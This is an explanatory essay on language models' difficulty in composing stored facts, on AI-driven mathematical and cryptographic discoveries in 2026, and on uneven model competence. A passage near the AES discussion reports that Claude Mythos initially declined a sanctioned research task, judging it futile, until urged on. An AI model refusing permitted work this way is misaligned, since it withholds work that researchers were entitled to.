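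This may explain a result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. Training on two-hop examples about 450 other trios of people and places did not help their models combine two new facts, but a model could sometimes combine a new fact with one it had learned in pretraining.

For this test, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts that linked invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions that combined a new fact with an older one about the real thing, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language. They repeated this with 17 sets of facts and 63 types of question. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the older ones. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected score of about 64% on the two-hop questions. The model scored about 20%, well short of that but clearly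 above chance.

Balesni and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the experiments with small models suggest a reason. The second step here is recalling Scala's creator, and pretraining text probably contains many passages that describe a programming language without naming it and then give more information about it. Llama's upper layers may have learned who created Scala from such passages, but Hay's birthplace was only ever the answer to a direct question about Hay.

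### Practice helps the people who take part

If a model needs to see facts in compositions, the obvious remedy is to add compositions to the training text. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of doing this with their invented people. During pretraining, they added compositions about one group and included only ordinary biographies of a second group. Friends and enemies always belonged to the same group, so no composition involved anyone from the second group.

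Some of the added text named the bridge entity and some left it out. A sentence that left it out might give the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend without saying that the friend is Thierry. The researchers wrote compositions both as ordinary sentences and as triples, a database format that lists a subject, a relation and an object. After pretraining, they trained the model on questions about three-quarters of the first group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the second group.

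| Compositions added in pretraining | First group, two hops | First group, three hops | Second group, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge entity | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Sentences that leave it out | 62% | 5% | 1% |
| Triples that leave it out | 79% | 5% | 1% |
| All four kinds | 83% | 4% | 1% |

Compositions made a large difference to the first group, but only if some of them left out the bridge entity, as the test questions did. None of the nine methods got the second group above 2%, although the model knew the individual facts about them.

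The high scores for the first group may not reflect composition. After reading when Zinedine's closest friend was born, the model can store the date as a fact about Zinedine without linking it to Thierry. The low scores on three-hop questions also suggest this, since a model that had learned to follow links should have managed some longer chains too. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations about particular people from the added text, rather than a general method.

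With triples that left out the bridge entity, however, accuracy on single facts about the second group fell to 40%, probably because compositions took up 70% of the training text and left less room for that group's biographies. In the best mixture, this accuracy was 83%.

The timing of such training may matter too. When the researchers left compositions out of pretraining and added two-hop questions only afterwards, adjusting a small number of parameters got the first group to 8%. Adjusting all of them worked for the first group, but the model then forgot much of what it knew about the second. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* recommends including examples of reasoning from early in pretraining, so that a model's internal states adapt to reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge. The advice rests partly on earlier experiments in which models trained on error-free mathematical solutions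 could later learn to correct errors only if the extra training was about as long as pretraining. However, none of the paper's 64 training runs compared early examples with late ones, and its two-hop questions put the facts in the prompt.

### Documents that share a sequence

Writing examples that combine each fact with others would be a huge task. An easier approach is to show the model related documents together so that it can learn the connections from them. This worked to some extent for Balesni and colleagues when both facts were in the same training document.

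Developers already join short documents into one training sequence, because sequences have a fixed length and a short document alone would leave space unused. This is called packing. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, tested whether it also affects what models learn. They trained three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles from two sets of multi-hop questions, with one to ten articles per sequence. They packed articles that the question sets listed together, including both those needed for an answer and misleading ones.

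Packing helped every model. On HotpotQA, one of the two sets, Gemma 2 2B answered 58.6% of questions correctly when each article had its own sequence and 64.6% with four articles per sequence. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 64.3% to 72.3% with two articles per sequence. Larger packs were not always better. With ten articles per sequence, 47% of the articles Gemma recalled under the right title had the wrong content, compared with 16% without packing.

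The benefit depended on the model being able to read across documents. When Prato and colleagues stopped tokens in one article from attending to those in another, most or all of the benefit disappeared. The pairings also had to change during training. When the same two articles stayed together in the same order throughout, Gemma scored 57.0%, slightly worse than without packing, perhaps because it came to rely on one article to recall the other.

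The models wrote out the articles they recalled before answering, so this was not a test of immediate answers, despite the word "latent" in the title. Much of the improvement came from recalling better articles. Packing may therefore help a model find related facts without helping it to combine them silently. It also needs more computing. With four articles per sequence, Gemma processed 2.8 million articles before it stopped improving, compared with 1.6 million without packing. Ordinary pretraining also has no list of which documents belong together.

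### Using the same layers twice

Another way to give the upper layers the facts stored in the lower layers is to use a looped transformer, which runs the text through the same stack of layers twice. The model needs only one copy of each fact, because it can look up Spielberg on the first pass and his birth year on the second.

Wang and colleagues tried this by making the top four layers of their model share parameters with the bottom four. The model slowly learned to answer questions about facts that had never appeared in a composition. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the same change raised accuracy from near chance to 97% when only the second fact was new to compositions, and to 84% when both were. With sentences built from real Wikidata facts, accuracy was 79% and 66%. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that models with this design could also follow longer chains than any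 in their training if they repeated the shared layers more times.

Looping also changed how the model represented the bridge entity. The researchers compared the internal state for a bridge entity halfway through the model with the model's state just after reading that entity's name. On a scale where 1 means the two states point in the same direction, their similarity was about zero in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model.

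A loop doesn't guarantee this, though. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that a looped model still made many mistakes on unfamiliar chains, even though the bridge entity was available before the second pass. Results were worse still in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), where neither an ordinary model nor a looped one correctly answered more than 1.2% of questions about facts that had never been part of a composition. Zhang and Chen trained their models on only two compositions per fact, or four in a repeat of the test, while looping had succeeded in studies that used about seven to thirteen.

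Zhang and Chen then built a looped model that, before its second pass, turns the bridge entity back into the form in which words enter the model. One version answered 99% of the unfamiliar questions correctly. When they passed on the bridge entity as an ordinary internal state, accuracy fell to 2%, even though the model had identified the right entity in at least 99.9% of cases. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can find the bridge entity in time and still fail because the entity is in the wrong form.

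The model reached 99% accuracy after an unusual kind of training, in which it had to predict only the last word of each sentence. Language models are normally trained to predict every word, including words that nothing earlier in the sentence determines, such as "birthplace" in "Anna's mother's birthplace is Leeds". When Zhang and Chen trained the same model this way, its accuracy on the unfamiliar questions peaked at 78% on average and had dropped to 49% by the end. It still recalled all the individual facts and nearly always found the bridge entity.

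To find the cause, Zhang and Chen replaced these unpredictable words with the full range of words that could have come next. Accuracy still declined, but it stayed at 99–100% when they also stopped training the model on everything before the answer in the two-hop sentences. Learning to predict the middle of such sentences seems to damage the model's ability to complete them, and Zhang and Chen don't know how. Their models were tiny and their sentences all followed one pattern, so large language models may not behave the same way.

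### A limit of the architecture or of the training?

One possible explanation for these results is the transformer's design. Without a loop, a model needs a separate copy of a fact for each place it might take in a chain. Two-hop questions can require two copies of every fact and four-hop questions four, which leaves less room for other facts. If this is the main problem, more parameters and more text should help little unless the model also gets more layers, and accuracy should fall quickly as chains get longer. Changing the design should then help even with the same training text.

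Alternatively, ordinary training may not reward combining facts. To predict the next word of an encyclopedia article, a model often needs the birth year of someone the article has named, but rarely that of someone it has described but not named. If so, a larger model trained on the same kind of text should be no better at combining facts, and adding examples of combined facts to the training text should help without changing the model's design. Facts that writers often combine should be easy for the model to combine, while obscure and recent ones should be hard.

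Under both readings, adding parameters alone shouldn't help much, and in small models it doesn't. Karmim and colleagues got 1% for the second group with both 124 million and 774 million parameters. But newer commercial models do much better than older ones on Greenblatt's two-hop questions. They may have more layers, a loop, or training text with more compositions, but their developers publish too little for outsiders to tell.

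Two further observations count against a simple shortage of layers as the explanation. First, deeper models don't necessarily leave a larger share of their layers for the second step. In Biran and colleagues' tests, the bridge entity appeared 28% of the way through Llama 3 8B and 34% of the way through Llama 3 70B. Second, filler text raised Gemini 3 Pro's score, although it adds no layers. Even with filler, a result from layer 12 is available only from layer 13 onwards. Filler could still help if it lets the model find the bridge entity in an earlier layer.

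Yang and colleagues found that models compose facts far better when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year, which fits the prediction about often-combined facts. Writers often refer to a country indirectly, for instance as someone's birthplace, and then mention its capital or language, but they seldom do the same with a year.

The failure most likely depends on both the model's design and its training text. The loop experiments show that a change of design can make facts usable that never appeared in a composition, which better training text did not achieve in any of the nine attempts by Karmim and colleagues. But Zhang and Chen's model had a suitable design and still lost much of its ability under ordinary training. The design of ordinary transformers probably requires a second copy of a fact, in the right form, in the later layers, and the training text determines which facts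 get one.

If this is right, more text will keep improving models on facts that people often combine, but new or rarely mentioned facts will lag behind. Suppose a company trains a model further on its staff records. The model may be able to name the head of the Lyon office and say where she studied, but fail when it has to answer immediately where the head of the Lyon office studied. It might correctly answer the same question about the president of France.

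## Can models reach new conclusions when they write out their reasoning?

A model that can't immediately name the university where the head of the Lyon office studied usually can if it writes down her name first. Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty of joining two stored facts. It is less clear whether writing them out also lets a model reach conclusions that nobody has reached before. For years there was little sign of this, but in 2026 models settled several well-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. A program can often check the answer in those fields, so the results are weaker evidence about the rest of science.

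### What a written step changes

Once a model has written "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*", the name enters the next forward pass at the first layer, like any word in the question, so it is available to every layer that might hold his birth year. The name is also now an input, as it was when the model learned his birth year.

Writing also lets a model take more steps in a row. A model with 32 layers can do at most 32 layers of work before it has to produce a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens, each token can depend on the ones before it, so the longest possible chain of work is about 32,000 layers.

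Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.8% on Greenblatt's questions when it could reason first, but below 31% on even the two-hop questions when it had to answer immediately.

Longer chains bring back the problem of unreliable steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 100 steps without an error in only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of attempts. A model therefore needs some way to notice its mistakes during long pieces of work, and research usually takes far more than 100 steps.

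### Patel's question

Some discoveries resemble answers to two-hop questions that nobody had asked. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn cold and numb, to unusually thick blood. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, but hardly anyone had cited the two groups together. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a small trial later gave the idea some support.

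In August 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why language models hadn't made discoveries by connecting facts from the enormous amount of text they had memorised. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice new connections. He has since asked other guests the same question.

Amodei answered that the models knew enough but weren't yet skilled enough to combine what they knew, and expected that to change soon. In 2025 the writer Scott Alexander answered instead that people also miss most of the connections between the things they know. Someone can use two words for decades before realising that they share a root.

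The number of possible connections makes this less surprising. A million facts can form about 500 billion pairs. A model that spent just 100 tokens on each pair would write 50 trillion tokens, and nearly all of the pairs would yield no new conclusion.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2025 that models also lack anything like daydreaming. People's minds wander between tasks and sometimes hit on a connection, while a model does nothing until someone gives it a prompt. Branwen proposed a program that would repeatedly draw pairs of ideas from a model's memory, prompt the model to look for a link between them, and use a second model to discard the bad suggestions.

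These answers lead to different predictions. If Amodei was right, better models should start making discoveries without much change in how people use them. If the difficulty is finding the right connection among billions, success should depend on long searches and a good way to reject wrong ideas. If models fail because nobody prompts them to think, a model might be capable of a discovery long before anyone asks it the right question.

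### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models refuted a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on since 1999. The conjecture concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem about variables that are each either true or false. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition on a list. A typical condition is "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

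Faster methods than trying every choice already existed, but their running times still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, holds that this is unavoidable. It states that, for some constant c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The new algorithms take about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so no such constant exists.

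Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to make the paper easier to follow. OpenAI, whose model had independently found a similar result, announced first.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's algorithm turns the list of conditions into a network of K nodes, with an edge between every pair. Each edge carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its edges. For one choice of strings, the algorithm multiplies the numbers from all the nodes. The sum of these products over every choice is the number of ways to meet all the conditions.

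Working out that sum directly takes far too long, since each extra bit doubles the number of choices. The algorithm therefore rewrites part of the calculation as a sum of simpler terms, some of them negative, with exactly the same total. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level of merging squares the number of nodes, K, that the method can handle, which doubles log K, while the running time's exponent per bit falls by a factor of √2. The exponent per bit is therefore proportional to 1/√log K, which gives the √log n in the running time.

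The model combined ideas from several parts of mathematics. The paper's 92 references include work on counting problems, on networks of tables like this one and on the octonions, a number system with eight dimensions. To apply the method to four nodes, Majdoddin uses an identity about sums of eight squares that is closely related to the octonions.

Both companies checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Human mathematicians then found simpler arguments. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted one within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

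The refutation has no practical use so far. For problems with as many conditions as variables, Majdoddin calculates that Anthropic's proved bound beats the best existing methods only once there are about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to about 2⁴²⁰, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow notes that the result also gives no new speedup for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

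Even the theoretical damage is limited. Computer scientists had used ETH to show that many other problems are hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of those results still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker conjecture from 1990.

### Matrix multiplication

The standard way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true limit to be 2, because the answer has n² entries and any method has to produce them all.

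OpenAI's models proved in 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two halves of the proof. For matrices with n = 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a trillion, n^(9/4) is a billion and n² is 100 million. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be very large.

The first half, released on 2 October, shows that methods can get as close to 9/4 as we like. It combines facts about multiplying polynomials with Strassen's theory for comparing how much computation such problems need at large sizes.

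The second half, released on 24 November, uses an unlikely mixture of ideas to show that no method can beat 9/4. If a method did, it could be used to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether the items in a list are all different, which they can do by sorting the list. A separate argument proves that these networks can't shrink below a certain size, so no such method exists. The proof treats the sizes as distances to find how far each round of shrinking could go. The critical case is a shape with three equal arms, whose geometry gives exactly 9/4.

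Lean has checked the exponent, but not the paper's lower bound on how many multiplications and divisions any method needs for each size of table. Several mathematicians have proved the first half again in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. The result is good evidence that models can produce a surprising combination of ideas. It is weaker evidence about what it takes to get one, because Maier gives no figures for how long the models searched or how much people directed them.

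### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message comes from its claimed sender. Its designers, including Leo Ducas and other researchers in the Netherlands, meant it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

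Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in such a lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find until Mythos found one. The number of operations needed to break the smallest version fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer, though the larger versions remained impractical to break.

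This is close to the kind of discovery Patel had in mind, because one of the two pieces was already in the literature. The search took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as unworkable, but another kept going and found a way to use it. The two exchanged messages until they agreed.

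The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about organisation, such as how to keep track of ideas. The result was easy to check because the attack can be run from start to finish.

### Which answers hold up?

Amodei's prediction has held up well. In 2023 no model could have produced any of these results, and by 2026 models from more than one company could. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that computers were a long way from filling in the details of one of his own proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs itself within five years.

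The results also show that skill wasn't enough without a long search. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that the model first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The two sessions used 31 million tokens in total. The model proved a partial result, raising the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

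But the models must have been good at choosing which facts to combine in these searches. A million facts can form 500 billion pairs. At 100 tokens a pair, the 14 million tokens behind Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm would have covered only 140,000 of them. The ability to choose promising pairs probably comes from training, and simple counts of possible connections leave out this part of discovery.

Models may also have been capable of some discoveries before anyone asked for them. In the same summer as the HAWK attack, Anthropic wanted Mythos to improve on the best attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model wouldn't try at first, and in one message it called AES "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need encouragement. It then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas.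 Over the next three days it received only three substantive messages, which mostly told it to stop looking for easy results. It found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, Anthropic's staff gave Mythos the same problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Mythos found a "cute, simple proof", in one engineer's words, and often took a different route from OpenAI's model. The engineer saw this as a sign of "serious overhang", meaning that models could already make discoveries that nobody had got out of them. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic's staff already knew that a model could solve the problem and that it was worth the effort.

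None of this tests Branwen's suggestion directly. The teams of agents resemble it in that some copies propose ideas and others criticise them. But people had chosen all of these problems, most of them decades earlier. Patel's question was about connections that a knowledgeable person would notice without looking for them, and none of these discoveries began that way.

These results also don't show that models can combine everything in their memory. Mythos began its work on HAWK by reading the literature, so much of what it combined was in its context. A model with enough tokens and access to the literature can get around the weakness that appears when it has to answer a two-hop question immediately, but it may still have that weakness.

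### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two parts. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and methods a person has learned, such as vocabulary or how to solve a quadratic equation. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems that none of those methods fits. Many people who study AI think language models have a great deal of crystallised intelligence and much less fluid intelligence.

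On this view, models do well on tests such as the American SAT because their training included so much similar material. Progress on each type of task would then depend on how much training material exists for it, so fields with little material would lag behind. Weak fluid intelligence would also be a serious disadvantage for a model that can't remember its solution to a new problem, since it would have to solve the problem again every time.

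Critics reply that the two can't be separated so neatly, because knowing how to explore an unfamiliar problem is partly a learned skill, and training on varied tasks may teach it. They also say that models are worse than the best people at learning new things, but that the gap keeps shrinking. Strong results in areas such as competitive programming, they add, may come from training on tasks with automatic scoring rather than from a large memory.

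Both sides use the ARC-AGI puzzles as evidence. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar, and models now solve the first two versions about as well as typical people, although the models may write tens of thousands of tokens for each puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, noticed that Gemini 3 referred to colours in its reasoning although it had received only numbers, so it had probably learned about the test's format in training. Leading models scored below 1% on the third version when it came out in 2026.

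The 2026 discoveries count against the strongest form of the view. Nobody had written down a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT, so a model couldn't have recalled one, and human experts hadn't refuted ETH in 27 years. But the discoveries are compatible with a weaker form, in which a model has learned an enormous number of methods, applies them in unusual combinations and makes up for poor judgement by trying more ideas than a person could. To distinguish this from fluid intelligence, we would need to compare how many attempts a model needs with how many a person with the same knowledge needs, and the discoveries don't come with that comparison.

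### Chess positions graded by novelty

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) varies how familiar a problem is, using 1,500 chess positions in three equal groups. The rules of chess are the same in every position, but models' training data contains far more about some positions than others.

The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the less familiar ones, the researchers started from the normal opening position, had each side make ten random legal moves, and dropped any resulting position that was in the database. The unfamiliar positions, which almost never come up in real games, had both kings and up to ten other pieces on each side, placed on random squares.

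Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move. A chess program, Stockfish, then calculated how much worse the model's move was than the best one, in hundredths of a pawn. Scores ranged from 0 for a perfect move to a maximum of 1,000, which the researchers also gave to illegal moves.

With as little reasoning as the settings allowed, Google's Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar chess positions, 8.2% of less familiar ones and 51.6% of unfamiliar ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence, because a player who has learned how a bishop moves should be able to move it legally in any position.

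The researchers also tested GPT-5 on the same positions with minimal and with moderate reasoning. The table shows the average loss from its moves, partly calculated from the percentages and overall averages they report, and the average number of tokens it used with moderate reasoning.

| Positions | Minimal reasoning | Moderate reasoning | Reduction | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 51 | 12 | 77% | 3,400 |
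| Less familiar | 493 | 72 | 85% | 11,800 |
| Unfamiliar | 846 | 299 | 65% | 17,000 |

Written reasoning greatly improved play in every type of chess position, but GPT-5's average move in an unfamiliar position was still about as damaging as losing a knight. Pleiss and colleagues point out that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions grew from a factor of 16 to 25. They conclude that written reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised.

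That conclusion is stronger than the results support. In absolute terms, reasoning helped most in the unfamiliar positions, where it saved 547 points per move, compared with 39 in the familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues prefer percentages because the starting scores were so different, but even then the reduction was not much smaller in unfamiliar positions (65%) than in familiar ones (77%). They also calculate that each 1,000 tokens brought a smaller improvement in unfamiliar positions, but this may only mean that those positions need more reasoning.

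The positions probably differ in difficulty. Leela Chess Zero, a program built for chess, never made an illegal move, but its average loss per move ranged from 4 to 54 across the three groups. Random positions are new to Leela too, so its results can't fully separate difficulty from novelty. The study had no human players, although Pleiss and colleagues cite evidence that people don't break the rules more often in strange positions.

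The researchers counted replies that were not properly written moves as illegal. Claude gave such replies in 14.4% of all positions, and they made up nearly half of its illegal moves. But Gemini rarely gave them, and the overall pattern was the same when the researchers used a different notation for the moves.

The experiment therefore supports a limited version of the crystallised view. Models that answer with little reasoning rely so heavily on familiar patterns that they break rules they can follow elsewhere. GPT-5 did much better with reasoning, even in positions that were very unlikely to be in its training data, so it was not just repeating known moves. The study didn't test reasoning in any model released after GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

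### Fields without a quick check

All three discoveries were in fields where mistakes are relatively easy to find. Quick checks let developers reward correct answers automatically during training. They also help during the search, because a model can try 650 bad ideas without losing much time if each one fails within minutes.

Whether a search is worthwhile can depend on how much it costs to check each idea. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of a model's ideas is right. If a program can test an idea for $1, a discovery costs about $1,000. If each test is a laboratory experiment that costs $10,000, the same discovery costs about $10 million, and clinical trials are far more expensive than laboratory experiments. For the search to be worthwhile when tests are this expensive, a model would have to be much better at screening its own ideas before anyone tested them.

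Some evidence suggests that this judgement is still weak. One copy of Mythos discarded the idea that led to the HAWK attack, and the model had to be persuaded to work on AES at all. Mistakes can also go unnoticed in mathematics. Maier notes that OpenAI had to withdraw three algebraic geometry papers because of a sign error. None had been checked in Lean.

People can check results that can't be tested by running them, but they do it slowly. The attack on AES can't be run in practice because it needs an impossibly large number of encrypted messages. Mythos took about a week to find it, and two of Anthropic's researchers, who weren't cryptographers, needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in cryptography as models produce more results.

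The AES result still gives some reason for optimism about other fields. The model had no complete test of its answer but got it right by combining mathematical arguments with small experiments. Reading the literature, proposing explanations and looking for an easy test are also useful in biology or economics. If training on mathematics improves those habits in general, some of the success should carry over to those fields.

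Fortnow doubts that it will extend even to every problem in mathematics. He still believes that settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in his field, requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, although he has given up predicting what it will prove next. Many important discoveries needed a new concept, not just a new use of old ones. The 3-SAT algorithm and the proof about matrix multiplication make the two harder to tell apart, because an unusual enough combination of known ideas can look like a new technique.

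Work such as Mollick's literature course has no conclusive test, not even a slow one. Fable 5.2 could check its claims against the sources, but it had no way to find out that a fifteen-week course with tests wasn't fun. Medical treatments can be tested, but only slowly. A model could read every paper on Raynaud's syndrome and suggest a hundred treatments in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to choose a few to try on patients and wait for the results.

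## Why does a model succeed at one task and fail at a similar one?

Two tasks that look alike to a person can be very different for a language model. Its training may have included thousands of examples of one and none of the other, or a program may have scored its practice attempts at only one. Sometimes only the form in which the question reaches the model differs. These differences can make a model's ability uneven even when it doesn't have to combine stored facts. More training of the same kind makes up for some of them, but others stay the same or get worse.

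### Puzzles that are too easy

The small model that Bhatia trained on the 15 puzzle is a simple example. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, had an ordinary program solve each one step by step, and trained a transformer to continue the resulting sequences. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, 2,996 of them with exactly the moves the program would have played. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

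Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also lost when the board was already solved and it only had to output a full stop. The model was confident in its first wrong moves, giving them a probability of more than 97%.

The reason is that only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so there was roughly a 70% chance that the million training boards included none. The model had probably practised only on hard puzzles, whereas people usually start with easy ones.

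In one sense, though, the model had seen plenty of nearly solved boards, because every training sequence passed through one just before the end. But the sequence always began with a description of a scrambled board, and the last move nearly always came after dozens of others. The model had practically no experience of starting from a nearly solved board, or of producing a full stop straight away. Although a person would see the same position, the model receives a different string of tokens when the board starts out nearly solved than when it gets there after dozens of moves.

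Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. A test on 3,000 random boards has only about a one in 1,000 chance of including a board within 20 moves of the solution.

Much larger models have failed at an even smaller puzzle. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four of them on the three-by-three 8-puzzle without letting them run code. Telling the models about their mistakes helped some, but many of their solutions were long and roundabout. In another test, a separate program offered the models only legal moves, and none solved a single puzzle. Too little training on such puzzles could explain this, but the researchers didn't vary the models' training data, and newer models may do better.

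People noticed early on that familiar problems can make a model look more capable than it is. ChatGPT easily solved an old riddle about which of three switches controls a light bulb upstairs. In Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*, the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama suggested that such successes mainly show how much of that kind of logic was in the training data. That explanation is too broad for the models of 2026, which have proved things nobody had written down. The best evidence that training data coverage matters in large models is probably the chess experiment, in which models made far more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions even though the rules were the same.

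### Gaps between known answers

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes mathematically how gaps in an AI's knowledge produce uneven results. It places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number. The AI has the correct answers at some points on the line. For a task between two of these points, it draws a straight line between the two known answers and takes the value at that task as its guess.

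How far off the guess is depends on how quickly the true answers change along the line. Gans assumes that they follow a random walk, so that the answers to two tasks differ by a random amount whose variance equals the distance between the tasks. For a task in a gap of length X, at a distance d from one end, the expected squared error is then

d(X − d) / X.

The expected squared error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of the gap, where it reaches X/4. Its average over the gap is X/6. For example, a task in the middle of a gap of length 8 has an error of 2, compared with 0.5 for a gap of length 2.

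Gans scatters the known points at random, so some gaps are much longer than others. If all the gaps were the same length, the errors would rise and fall in a regular pattern. The AI always makes the best guess it can from the known points, but its performance is still uneven.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Gans explains the consequences for users with a bridge. The pylons are the known answers, and the planks between them sag more if the span is longer. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is

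0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

If they need this figure to be below 6 metres, they will wrongly conclude from the engineer's average that the bridge is safe. Statisticians call this effect the inspection paradox.

The table compares this bridge with a regular one and with one that has twice as many pylons. The last column applies Gans's formula to tasks spread evenly along the bridge.

| Alternating spans | Engineer's average | Average under the walker's feet | Average squared error |
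|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m and 5 m | 5 m | 5 m | 0.83 |
| 2 m and 8 m | 5 m | 6.8 m | 1.13 |
| 1 m and 4 m | 2.5 m | 3.4 m | 0.57 |

The first two bridges look equally good to the engineer, although the uneven one has a third more error. The effect is larger when the known points are scattered at random. With λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what you would calculate from the average gap.

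Even a correct average doesn't tell users which answers to trust. In Gans's model, a user gains

1 − (squared error / q)

from each answer, where q is large if mistakes are cheap or easy to catch. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones should use the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ). At exactly that point, they gain nothing on average, because the bad answers cancel out the good ones. Now suppose they could see the expected error of each answer in advance and ignore the answers that weren't worth using. By Gans's formulas, they would gain about 0.34 per task, a third of what they would get from an AI that never made mistakes. The AI is the same in both cases.

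The consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand case had no such signal, and the model's fluent writing probably made things worse. Users can learn from experience where a model is reliable, but Gans shows that this takes a long time when tasks differ in many ways, because each answer is evidence only about similar tasks.

Gans doesn't test the model against data, and some of its assumptions favour the theory. It assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, regardless of where the known points are. In practice, people ask most often about the subjects they write about most, so many users may spend less time in the gaps than the model implies. Those with unusual questions would still end up there, and other users' good results would give them little warning.

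### The one sum that mattered

According to the theory, uneven ability comes from missing knowledge. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looked for other causes by training small networks to play a record-keeping game. Because the rules are simple, we know exactly which intermediate results a player needs.

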